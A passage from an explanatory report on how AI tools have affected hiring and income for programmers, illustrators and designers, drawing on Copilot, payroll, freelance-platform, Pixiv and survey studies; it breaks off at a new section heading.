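A year after their review, companies were hiring 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers a month than companies that had not yet been reviewed. This is an average over all the reviewed companies, but the review changed the decision about buying Copilot at only about one in five. The rest would have bought it anyway or still had not bought it. If reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, that fifth must account for the whole difference, so their hiring must have fallen several times as much.

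The 29 per cent estimate comes from quarterly data, where the two figures are slightly different. The calculation uses logarithms:

`−0.073 / 0.215 = −0.34, and e^(−0.34) = 0.71`

The difference in hiring was about 7 per cent, and the difference in the chance of having Copilot was 21.5 percentage points. Companies that bought Copilot because of the review hired 29 per cent fewer technical workers than they otherwise would have. A company that used to hire about 55 a quarter would hire 39. In the monthly figures, the fall is 34 per cent.

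Dividing by a small number also magnifies the uncertainty. The 95 per cent range for the quarterly estimate runs from a fall of 61 per cent to a rise of 9 per cent. The 7.6 per cent figure is narrowly statistically significant, so there is stronger evidence that hiring fell than of how far it fell.

The number of technical workers who left did not change significantly, and Raymond and Dillon can rule out a rise of more than about 12 per cent. Technical headcount did not change significantly either, but a year is too short to detect much. The average company had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6 per cent cut in hiring means 16 fewer hires in a year, or 2 per cent of the technical staff. Raymond and Dillon estimated that headcount fell by 1.6 per cent, which they could not distinguish from zero, and they calculate that the hiring shortfall would have to last about two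 years to be detectable. Hiring could therefore have fallen even though Chen and Stratton did not find a change in employment.

A year after the review, the companies also had 14 per cent fewer technical vacancies open, although this estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Vacancies did not take measurably longer to fill, which suggests that companies wanted fewer people and weren't just struggling to find them.

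### Junior jobs with a lot of coding

To find out which jobs were affected, Raymond and Dillon had a language model read descriptions of positions that began before Copilot's launch and estimate how much of each job was coding. The average was 47 per cent for software engineers, 22 per cent for quality assurance engineers and 7 per cent for systems engineers. Hiring fell among juniors in roles with more coding, but it did not fall reliably more among juniors in general or in roles with more coding overall.

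| Workers | Estimated change in quarterly hiring | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Junior software engineers | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +24% | −22% to +122% |

The individual estimates are imprecise, and the one for experienced engineers is consistent with either a substantial fall or a substantial rise. The overall pattern is more reliable because it holds across all eight technical roles in the study. The estimates for junior hiring are negative in the four roles with the most coding and positive in the four with the least. The share of junior technical hires who entered the code-heavy roles fell from 72 to 52 per cent.

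Companies also became choosier about experienced software engineers. New hires were about 1.3 years further on from their first degree and 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a postgraduate degree. External recruitment fell by 13 per cent among reviewed companies, while the number of posts filled internally did not change significantly. It is therefore fair to say that experienced hiring did not fall overall, but experienced engineers looking for a new employer may still have found it harder to get hired.

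These results count against the bottleneck version of the "wrong problem" view, which predicted that junior hiring would stay roughly level. The separability view explains the pattern better, and Raymond and Dillon also suggest that coding is easier to separate from a junior's job than from an experienced engineer's. People who expect replacement also predicted that juniors would be replaced first. During the study, Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions, so the results can't show whether agents will later have the same effect on senior jobs.

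Managers also hire according to what they expect to need, so some may have cut junior posts because of what they thought AI would do. Those managers could reverse the cuts if AI does less than they expected.

### How much of the hiring slump Copilot explains

Across all the companies in the study, technical hiring fell from 55.3 people a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. This is the actual fall from all causes, and it is a coincidence that the numbers are almost the same as those in the estimate for Copilot. Raymond and Dillon calculate that Copilot explains between 10 and 51 per cent of the fall. They get the low figure by applying the average effect of a review to every company, and the high figure by assuming that every company with Copilot cut hiring as much as those that bought it because of a review.

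Even if the high figure is right, about half of the slump had other causes. Hiring rates at these companies started to fall in March 2022, ten months before the launch, as interest rates rose and technology companies ended their pandemic expansion. American tax rules for software research also changed.

The estimates cover one tool at large, established firms up to mid-2025, so they don't show what happened to programmers as a whole. A graduate rejected by a bank may have found work at a smaller company, or the bank may have taken business from rivals, who then hired fewer people too.

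### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines the wider economy using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The latest version, from August 2026, covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI and divides them into five equal groups.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This is the study's headline gap, up from 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the ADP sample as a whole grew by about 6 per cent.

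As at the companies with Copilot, the change came through hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate than before. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly ask Claude to do tasks for them, and did not appear where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

The figures cover every exposed occupation, from software development to customer service. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites an earlier finding from the same research that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was about 20 per cent below its late-2022 peak by September 2025. The gap across all exposed occupations persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations and technology firms, so a slump in the technology industry cannot be the only cause.

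They do not claim that AI caused it. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and when the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points and was no longer clearly different from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates. AI may also have hurt them itself, because it is good at the sort of knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for the share of graduates removes part of AI's effect.

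Timing is a further difficulty. More and less exposed jobs were already following different paths during the pandemic, and *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the decline began before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that by November 2022 exposed jobs had returned to about their pre-pandemic position, so the later fall was not a return to normal. The fall also kept growing long after interest rates had peaked.

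The change looks milder in the US government's household survey. According to *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), young people's employment was level or slightly up in the most exposed occupations, while it grew by 7 to 8 per cent in others. The share of all 22- to 25-year-olds with a job fell only slightly, from 72.3 per cent in most of 2022 to 72.0 per cent between July 2025 and September 2026.

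Part of the disagreement has little to do with software. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen explain in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the payroll records and national surveys differ mainly in education, health care and public administration.

### Companies exposed to agents

Agents spread mostly after the Copilot study ended. OpenRouter passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models and records how often a model responds by calling another program, for instance to run code or open a file. These responses accounted for 8.5 per cent of the text its models processed in September 2025 and 76.8 per cent a year later.

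Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, used these records to study 1,784 publicly traded American companies. Because they could not see which companies used agents, they measured whether a company's share price tended to rise in weeks when agent use grew unusually fast, allowing for movements in the whole market. They treated companies with a stronger link as more exposed, and compared this exposure with 34.8 million job advertisements.

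A company whose exposure was one standard deviation above average (higher than at roughly five-sixths of companies, if exposure follows a bell curve) had 2.1 per cent slower growth in job advertisements over the next six months. After Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 at the end of September 2025, the difference over six months was 4.7 per cent. More and less exposed companies had followed similar trends before the release. The slowdown was concentrated in non-senior jobs and was not significant for senior ones. Advertised pay did not fall.

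The pattern resembles the one at companies with Copilot, but the evidence is much less direct. Each measure of exposure relies on at most 26 weeks of share prices, which also reflect interest rates, profits and investor sentiment. Borri and colleagues found that more exposed companies later mentioned AI agents more often in their official reports. The difference was only 1.4 percentage points, though that is about a quarter of the 5.5 per cent average. The results also cover all occupations, and the largest estimated slowdown was in health care, where programmers are a small part of the workforce. The study is a reason to expect that agents have continued the fall in junior hiring, but it can't show this for programmers.

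### What a finding of no effect can rule out

Several other studies compared occupations and found no clear fall in employment in those highly exposed to AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, calculated how large an effect these studies could have missed.

American workers reported that generative AI saved them 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their working hours. If employers had cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, a workforce of 1,000 would have shrunk by 14 to 22 people. A change that small is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in employment.

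Meng and Chen repeated two of the comparisons with household survey data. In the first, workers saved about 0.36 hours for every hour they spent using AI. If employers converted all of that saved time into job cuts, employment would fall by about 0.36 per cent for each 1 per cent of working time spent with AI. The data are consistent with a fall of up to 0.39 per cent. In the second comparison, full conversion would reduce employment by 0.35 per cent, and the data are consistent with a fall of up to 0.45 per cent. Neither comparison rules out that employers cut jobs in full proportion to the time saved.

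They also can't rule out that there were no job losses. The calculation assumes that every occupation responds to AI in the same way, and Meng and Chen acknowledge that they made some choices after seeing the results. But the calculation shows that, at the amount of use workers reported, even the worst case would have been hard to detect, so "no clear effect" is not evidence that AI leaves employment unchanged.

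### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from studies counting different things. Raymond and Dillon showed this with a standard comparison of companies in their data that eventually bought Copilot and those that never did. Relative to the other companies and to earlier years, the buyers hired about 10 per cent less after November 2022, but their technical headcount was almost 7 per cent higher. Depending on which measure they chose, a researcher could use the same companies to argue that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them.

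Both results come from the boom of 2021, when the buyers hired many people. This made their later hiring look low by comparison and left them with more staff. It may also help explain why another Copilot study, by Baird and colleagues, found that adoption was correlated with more entry-level hiring.

Studies that pool all ages can miss a change among young workers. Those aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so an 11 per cent fall in employment among those in jobs exposed to AI barely affects the total.

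Most studies also give each occupation a fixed exposure score, although employers can change what a job involves. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used a language model to identify the tasks in about 9.4 million American job advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025. From late 2023, the advertised work contained fewer tasks that AI could speed up. About 52 per cent of this decline came from employers advertising different kinds of jobs, and 39 per cent came from changing the tasks listed for the same kinds of jobs, which a study that only counts job titles would miss. The rest came from the two changes together.

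| Study | Who it covers | How it measures AI | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond and Dillon | Technical workers at large companies, to June 2025 | Purchases of Copilot, timed by contract reviews | 29% fewer hires, no clear change in headcount |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | All occupations, to June 2026 | Exposure of each occupation | Young workers in exposed jobs 19% behind their peers |
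| Borri and colleagues | Job advertisements by listed companies, to mid-2026 | Link between share prices and use of agents | Slower growth in non-senior vacancies |
| Meng and Chen | All occupations, household survey | Exposure, adjusted for hours spent using AI | No clear effect, but large job losses relative to use not excluded |

Most studies that look separately at junior workers find that their position has worsened. The studies differ on how much of this AI caused, and only the Copilot study uses something close to an experiment to separate AI's effect from the economy's.

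### Official counts

American statistics count "computer programmers" separately from "software developers", who do more of the design. If AI code generators mainly replace coding, programmers should suffer first.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a survey of employers for May 2025, has the newest counts: 92,230 computer programmers and 1,687,890 software developers. Raymond and Dillon reproduce these figures. There are about 18 developers for every programmer, so a headline about the collapse of "programmers" may concern only a small part of the trade. The survey leaves out the self-employed, and it would be slow to show a sudden change because it combines responses from November 2022 to May 2025.

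The household survey, in which people describe their own jobs, has a longer record for the narrower title. FRED's *Employed full time*, a data series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives these numbers of full-time computer programmers:

| Year | Full-time computer programmers |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 689,000 |
| 2007 | 485,000 |
| 2022 | 422,000 |
| 2023 | 375,000 |
| 2024 | 325,000 |
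| 2025 | 352,000 |

The household count of programmers is nearly four times the employers' count, probably because many people call themselves programmers when their employer would class them as developers. The household count fell by 23 per cent between 2022 and 2024, but AI may not be the cause, since the count also fell by 30 per cent between 2000 and 2007, before AI code generators existed, and rose by 8 per cent in 2025, while they were improving quickly. For a quarter of a century, employers have either needed fewer programmers or given them other job titles.

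The Bureau of Labor Statistics has projected that the number of computer programmers will fall by 6 per cent between 2024 and 2034, with about 5,500 openings a year, all to replace people who leave. The bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) projects growth of 7.3 per cent for computer and mathematical occupations as a whole between 2025 and 2035, twice the rate for all jobs. The bureau generally makes only cautious adjustments for new technology, so these projections are weak evidence against rapid change.

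### Layoffs blamed on AI

The fall in hiring has drawn less attention than layoffs, which companies announce and sometimes attribute to AI. Commentators linked AI to cuts at Block, Snap and Intuit in 2026. Block, a payments company, was unusually explicit about the link. In February its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000, and said that smaller teams with AI tools could do more. He also said that the business was strong, and did not attribute the cuts to falling sales.

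Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of explanation "AI washing", in which a company credits AI with cuts it would have made anyway. Investors may prefer to hear about efficient new technology than about managers who hired too many people. The suspicion is reasonable in Block's case, because the company expanded rapidly during the pandemic and Dorsey acknowledged that it had overhired.

New York State provides a partial check. Since March 2025, it has asked employers on its mass-layoff form whether automation played a part. According to press reports, no employer had said yes after most of a year. Companies have less reason to boast on a legal form than in a letter to shareholders, so this supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But companies may also leave the box blank to avoid bad publicity, and a manager who expects ten people with AI to do the work of fifteen may not think of that as automation.

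Some evidence indicates that AI washing doesn't fully explain the layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Hyman and others that found suggestive signs of more layoffs among Californian graduates in AI-exposed jobs. AI washing alone would not make layoffs rise more in those jobs than in others, but technology graduates could also have been vulnerable for other reasons.

AI can also lead to layoffs even if it can't yet do the work. A company may cut staff to pay for computing power, or because its managers believe predictions that later turn out to be wrong. Such cuts are poor evidence of what the tools can do. So far, the larger studies suggest that a lack of new job openings has hurt young programmers more than layoffs have.

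### Where judgement will come from

Companies that hire fewer juniors still need experienced engineers, and Raymond and Dillon found that these companies have raised their standards for experienced engineers. Each company has an incentive to let others train juniors, but they can't all do so.

A programmer who spends two years writing routine functions also learns which faults recur, how the system behaves under load and whom to ask about an odd payroll rule. Much of this knowledge is tacit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, while employment of young workers fell in those that depend on textbook knowledge. AI may therefore be making experience more valuable and harder to get.

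In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an experiment connected with Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete two short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on the library without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults. The assistant's users finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

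People who had the assistant write the code tended to do badly on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain ideas did much better. Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these ways of using it, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. The experiment also lasted about an hour and tested a single library. It shows that a programmer can complete a task with AI and learn little from it, but it does not show that years of working with AI produce worse engineers.

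The result is most worrying for debugging, because the main argument for keeping people involved is that they can check what AI produces. Schools and employers could make juniors solve some problems without AI, as flight schools make pilots practise without the autopilot. But an employer would have to pay for the slower work and might not benefit from it.

Enrique Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes this problem in an economic model. Young workers learn by working beside experienced ones on entry-level tasks. Automating those tasks raises output immediately, but fewer young people acquire the skills, so the next generation has less to pass on. Ide roughly estimates that this could lower long-run annual growth in American output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points, depending on how much entry-level work AI takes over. AI assistants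 can make up for some of the loss by helping people who never learned the skills, but they can also give young workers less reason to learn them.

An invented example shows why companies may not correct this themselves. Suppose a junior costs $80,000 in the first year and does routine work worth $60,000. The company loses $20,000 that year, and recovers it if the junior then stays for a year or two at a wage slightly below the value of their work. If AI can do most of the routine work for almost nothing, the junior's first year of work may be worth only $20,000, and the loss grows to $60,000. The company then has to keep the junior much longer to break even, while a competitor that paid for no training can offer them a higher wage.

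Beginners also face more competition for the posts that remain. *The Capability Transfer* cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that people with at least ten years' experience sent 30 per cent of applications for entry-level jobs in May 2026. The figures cover all kinds of work and may partly reflect a slow job market, but an employer who can fill a junior post with an experienced person has even less reason to train a beginner.

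Juniors may instead learn through different work. In the Copilot study, junior hiring did not fall in roles with little coding, such as systems and infrastructure engineering, where people keep software running and investigate failures. Wang and colleagues also found that employers were changing both the tasks in junior jobs and the kinds of junior jobs they advertised. Juniors who spend two years investigating why a payment system fails may learn at least as much about judging code as they would by writing functions, but no study has yet followed such juniors for long enough to find out.

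## What has happened to the work of illustrators and designers

Most programmers work for an employer, but many illustrators sell pictures one at a time, so a fall in demand for their work may not appear in payroll records. Some of the best evidence comes from Pixiv, a Japanese website where artists post drawings in the style of Japanese animation and comics. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found that Pixiv's illustrators posted about 10 per cent less, relative to its comic artists, after a good image generator for this style went on sale.

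### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

An American company released the image generator NovelAI on 3 October 2022, for as little as $10 a month. Other generators already existed, but NovelAI was much more popular with Pixiv's users, who have tagged about 360,000 posts with its name and only 22,000 with DALL-E or Midjourney. In November 2022, about 22 per cent of new illustrations on the site were AI-generated, compared with 4 per cent of new comics.

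AI spread more slowly in comics because a character has to look the same in every panel. When Kim and colleagues asked NovelAI twice for the same character playing the guitar in a business suit, the two pictures had different guitar straps and shirt buttons. Either picture would work as a single illustration, but a reader would notice the change between panels.

The data cover 10.5 million posts from April 2021 to March 2023, by about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch. Fewer than one in 200 of these artists later posted mainly AI pictures. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted about 90 per cent of the AI content, and those who relied on AI averaged 15 posts a month, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator. The study therefore mostly measures what happened to artists who faced competition from AI but did not use it, although it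 would not detect AI use by anyone who used a generator only for first sketches.

Kim and colleagues used difference-in-differences. They compared each artist's uploads with the same artist's earlier record, and compared illustrators with comic artists who drew the same franchise in the same month, so that a new Pokémon game, for instance, would not distort the result. The two groups had followed similar trends before the launch. Afterwards, the estimated coefficient for illustrators was −0.107, which converts to a percentage as follows:

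`e^(−0.107) = 0.899, a fall of 10.1 per cent`

The fall was 11.3 per cent for posts made without AI. It also varied between groups of illustrators:

| Illustrators | Monthly uploads relative to similar comic artists |
|---|---|
| Those who mostly link to something for sale | −14.3% |
| All others | −9.4% |
| Most prolific 1 per cent | about −15% |
| Least prolific half | about +7% |

The first row shows that, among artists who sell their work, comic artists' uploads rose relative to illustrators' after the launch. Comic artists who sell their work posted about 12 per cent more relative to other comic artists. The row does not mean that commercial illustrators cut back the most, because the same estimates imply that their uploads held up about 6 per cent better than those of illustrators with nothing to sell.

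Viewers also paid less attention to illustrations. Pixiv users bookmark pictures they like, and the number of new bookmarks per illustration fell by 28.5 to 32.4 per cent relative to comics. This matters for artists' incomes because they use free posts to attract subscribers and customers. Individually, AI pictures were less popular than human-made illustrations, with an average of 63 bookmarks a month in their first three months compared with 75, but there were suddenly a great many of them.

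Illustrators lost this attention even though Pixiv took some steps to separate AI pictures from human-made ones. According to *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024), the site made artists label AI pictures from late October 2022, ranked them separately and let viewers hide them. It has also banned AI work from Fanbox, where many of its artists sell subscriptions. The ban protects illustrators from AI competitors on Fanbox, but not from losing viewers who might have subscribed.

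The losses were greater for franchises with more AI competition. Kim and colleagues measured this competition by dividing the number of AI illustrations that newcomers posted about a franchise each month by the monthly number of illustrations it had attracted before the launch. This ratio was high for the video game *Genshin Impact* and low for Pokémon. Each increase of 0.1 in the ratio went with a further fall of about 11 per cent in bookmarks and 1.5 per cent in uploads, though the link with uploads could be due to chance. The most exposed illustrators also moved slightly away from subjects popular with AI users and covered a few more franchises.

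This comparison tests fairly directly whether context protects workers. Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv draw in the same style and often draw the same characters, so a difference in drawing skill is unlikely to explain the result. But comic artists have to make each panel fit the ones around it, while illustrators make single pictures. The illustrators lost out first, as the separability view predicted.

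However, the test covers only a narrow kind of context, such as keeping a character's hair the same from panel to panel. It does not cover working out what a client wants or answering for a mistake. The obstacle was also a technical weakness of a 2022 generator, and the data end six months after its launch, which is too early to show whether comic artists stay safer once models can repeat a character reliably.

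The 10 per cent figure also depends on the comparison with comic artists. It overstates the harm to illustrators if viewers tired of AI illustrations turned to comics, and understates it if AI discouraged comic artists too. The figure measures uploads, not paid work. Only about 2 per cent of the illustrators counted as commercial, and Kim and colleagues could not see what anyone earned.

### Other art sites and stock pictures

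Kim and colleagues cite two earlier studies of prominent digital artists and photographers, by Lin and by Peukert and others, which found larger falls in uploads, of 21 to 38 per cent. The most prolific illustrators on Pixiv also cut back the most, so studies of well-known artists probably overstate the effect on artists in general.

*At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) tracked uploads to the art sites ArtStation and DeviantArt from January 2021 to October 2023. Uploads fell on ArtStation and rose on DeviantArt, and established artists posted less while newer ones posted more. The study has no comparison group, so AI may not be the cause. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, found that image generators made the artists who used them more productive, but their pictures became less novel on average.

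Stock illustration should show replacement most clearly because it is a very weak bundle of tasks. In 2025, Goldberg and Lam examined how generative AI affected a marketplace for creative goods. Kim and colleagues list that study among those that found a similar "chilling effect", in which people contributed less after AI arrived.

A stock illustrator can lose income even if customers buy more pictures. Suppose AI doubles the number of pictures in a catalogue, all equally attractive, and lower prices or better choice raise total revenue by 30 per cent. Average revenue per picture then falls to 65 per cent of its earlier level (1.3/2 = 0.65), so an illustrator with the same number of pictures earns 35 per cent less. An illustrator who can make pictures much faster with AI may still earn more than before.

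### Commissions on freelance sites

Advertisements for freelance work indicate illustrators' incomes more directly than uploads do. *Who Is AI Replacing?*, an early study by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, used 1.4 million advertisements from July 2021 to July 2023 to compare work that AI could do with work that depended more on manual skills. According to the technology news site The Decoder, demand for graphic designers and 3D modellers fell by 17 per cent after image generators appeared. Advertisements for work that ChatGPT could do fell by 21 per cent after its launch, relative to those for the more manual work.

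Plagiarism Today's *Does AI Replace Human Creators?* (2024) points out, however, that image-related jobs had peaked six months before the generators came out. The generators may have sped up a decline that had already begun for other reasons, such as the end of the pandemic boom in online work.

More recent figures suggest that clients are posting fewer small jobs. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that Upwork's managers acknowledged early in 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. Many design commissions are that small. The median project in the Remote Labor Index, which includes a lot of design work, cost $200.

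According to the same article, the data company Vollna counted fewer job advertisements in 11 of Upwork's 12 main categories in 2025, including falls of 32 per cent in writing, 27 per cent in IT and networking, and 20 per cent in translation. A fall in design jobs would therefore not be enough to show that image generators were responsible, because a weaker economy or clients moving to other sites could also have caused it.

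GigRadar (2026), which sells tools for finding work on Upwork, groups jobs in a more useful way for testing the separability view. In the second quarter of 2026, advertisements for work that a freelancer delivers as a single file, such as a poster, fell by 19.9 per cent, while those for work that needs a live person, such as a redesign that takes six meetings, fell by only 1.6 per cent. The separability view predicts this difference, although the single-file category presumably includes plenty of work other than pictures.

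In GigRadar's figures, jobs worth more than $5,000 fell the most, by 18.8 per cent, and jobs worth less than $100 fell the least. This is hard to reconcile with Upwork's remark about small contracts. The pattern also counts against the separability view if a large budget usually means a long project with many connected parts.

The two sources also disagree about beginners. GigRadar found that expert-level jobs fell by 19.1 per cent and entry-level jobs by 10.9 per cent, whereas 虎嗅网 reports that entry-level jobs fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, much more than the market as a whole. The figures cover different periods, and neither set covers illustration alone. Freelance work has reasonably clearly shrunk, but these figures don't show which illustrators have lost the most work.

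Upwork's own *In-Demand Skills 2026* is more optimistic. It states that image generators have not reduced demand for illustration skills, and notes that the ten skills most in demand in each category are mostly unchanged. But those rankings could stay the same even if demand fell across a whole category. Upwork also earns money when clients hire through its site, so it has a reason to reassure both clients and freelancers.

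### The price of a job

AI may also change which freelancers clients choose and how much they pay. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They used a language model to convert each freelancer's profile, including education, work history, portfolio and past ratings, into numbers. They then trained another model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win in a quarter, and measured how much its predictions relied on skills and record compared with hourly rate.

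After ChatGPT's launch, the importance of skills and record in hiring freelancers fell by 7.8 per cent in the categories most exposed to AI, relative to a category with no exposure, while the importance of price rose by 1.1 per cent. Both effects grew over time. These figures show what predicts who gets hired, not how much freelancers earn. However, the advantage of a strong profile also shrank in exposed categories, and work shifted towards people who charged less, which suggests that experienced freelancers' position was weakening.

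Suppose a café owner who wants a new menu can hire a designer with twenty years' experience at $70 an hour or a beginner at $25. If both can make a decent menu with AI, the owner has less reason to pay for experience, as Autor and Thompson's model predicts when a machine takes over the expert part of a job. In the Copilot study, by contrast, employers became choosier about software engineers. One possible reason for the difference is that an employer depends on an engineer's judgement for years, while the café owner only needs one menu.

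Siddiq and Zhang's results cover every kind of work on the site, from accounting to design, so they may not hold for illustration. The profiles and hourly rates come from a single snapshot in March 2026, which leaves out people who had already closed their accounts. Those people may have been among the worst affected.

Lower prices can also come with more jobs. Upwork (2026) reports that the number of new contracts for "generative AI and creative production" rose by 90 per cent in a year, while earnings per contract fell. 虎嗅网 puts that fall at 13 per cent. Together, these figures imply that total earnings from this work rose:

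`1.90 × 0.87 = 1.65`

That is a rise of 65 per cent. A freelancer who won the same number of contracts as before would earn 13 per cent less, while one whose contracts grew with the market would earn much more. But the work involves AI, so much of the money may have gone to people other than traditional illustrators. Some of the growth may also come from jobs that clients would once have advertised as ordinary design work.

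OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study, *Work at the Frontier: AI's effect on freelance work*, in November 2026. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Upwork builds AI tools with OpenAI's models, and the two companies have begun offering Upwork's services inside ChatGPT (Yeung, 2026, *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers*).

Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), an article for Indian freelancers, explains the study's figures on pay. AI-related advertisements offered fixed-price budgets about 52 per cent higher than other advertisements for the same kind of work in the same month, but hourly rates only 1.5 per cent higher. AI-related hourly contracts involved about 41 per cent more hours in their first 90 days. The larger budgets therefore probably paid for more work rather than higher hourly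 rates, although the fixed-price and hourly figures come from different contracts.

This comparison shows how AI-related design jobs differ from other design jobs, but not whether clients are advertising fewer design jobs altogether, which would be the most important change for illustrators. An earlier claim by Upwork has a similar weakness. The company said in 2025 that designers who used AI image tools earned a premium, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025), but those designers may have been better paid before they took up the tools.

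### Artists in national statistics

National data appear to show less disruption than data from the freelance sites. A 2026 study by the economist Christos Makridis in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* compared pay, employment and hours in artistic occupations that were more and less exposed to AI, before and after late 2022. It used employers' records and household surveys, which also cover the self-employed.

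One study found no clear fall in earnings in the more exposed occupations. Most estimates were close to zero, and some were slightly positive. The results for employment were less consistent, and some suggested weaker growth in exposed occupations. Hours changed more clearly than earnings. Artists said they used AI mostly for ideas, drafts, learning and basic tasks, which is more consistent with a change in how they work than with immediate replacement.

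Makridis measured an occupation's exposure by how many of its tasks a language model could do or help with. This measure suits writers much better than illustrators, who compete mainly with image generators. It counts an illustrator's emails as exposed but may not count the drawing itself.

This can even reverse the result. In an invented example, writers have an exposure score of 0.8 and lose 2 per cent of their jobs to language models, while illustrators score 0.2 and lose 8 per cent of theirs to image generators. Based on these scores, jobs would appear to hold up better in occupations more exposed to AI. The study is therefore decent evidence that language models did not quickly cut artists' pay, but weak evidence about image generators. Siddiq and Zhang use scores from the same source, so their comparison may also misclassify image-making jobs.

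Makridis also studied only the early years. More recent job counts are worse, though they can't show the cause. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, calculates that American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Employment in graphic design has fallen after years of relative stability. In-person entertainment, which AI can't easily supply, has kept growing.

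Most of the losses were elsewhere. Film and sound recording lost more than 100,000 jobs, and publishing lost over 70,000. Politano notes that Hollywood has also consolidated, companies have moved production abroad, and audiences have turned to social media. Newspapers and magazines were losing jobs for decades before image generators. The contrast with live entertainment suggests that AI has contributed, but most of these other pressures also affect digital media more than concerts.

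### What artists say about their work

Surveys can reach people whose commissions don't appear in job counts. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 378 professional artists between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026). The artists included illustrators, graphic designers, animators and tattooists. Jiang is also a professional illustrator.

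| Response | Share of artists |
|---|---|
| AI has reduced opportunities to earn | 90% |
| They never use image generators in their work | 88% |
| They compete with AI | 80% |
| AI has reduced job security or made clients less stable | 75% |
| AI has disrupted their employment or business | 61% |
| AI has reduced their income | 54% |

Artists answered more negatively about opportunities than about income, on which 43 per cent reported no clear effect. They know their own income better than they know how many clients would have hired them without AI. The 54 per cent figure for income is therefore probably the more reliable of the two, though it still depends on each artist's judgement of what caused the loss.

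The sample is also unlikely to be typical. Jiang and colleagues found 35 of the artists through trusted contacts and flyers at a convention, and the other 343 online, after Jiang asked artists in their network to share an invitation on social media. The online recruits had to prove that they were professionals, for instance by showing a portfolio. But the invitation said the survey was about AI's effects on the workplace, and 99 per cent of respondents disliked generative AI. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that people with strong, negative views may have been more likely to take part.

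A Japanese survey found a much lower figure. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that about a tenth of respondents had lost income, although 62.9 per cent neither used AI tools nor planned to. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the two surveys also differ in country and mix of professions, but it is a good reason not to apply the American percentages to all artists.

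The survey's written answers better show how AI affects different kinds of work. Artists whose clients discouraged AI were mostly freelancers or dealt directly with customers, and these clients worried about copyright, quality and reputation. One illustrator found that publishers enforced bans on AI while advertisers increasingly used it. Pressure to use AI came mainly from employers who expected it to save time, and a third of all respondents said people now expected work faster.

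Some clients bring an AI-generated picture and ask the artist to work from it. This partly supports the "wrong problem" view, because the client still needs a professional to finish the job. But the client has taken over some of the early search for an idea, which Schön considered central to design.

A few artists had benefited. One illustrator and printer had gained customers who wanted handmade work. A graphic designer was living on a single contract for work so specialised that it was hard to replace, and put this down to luck.

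### Commissions, salaries and in-house work

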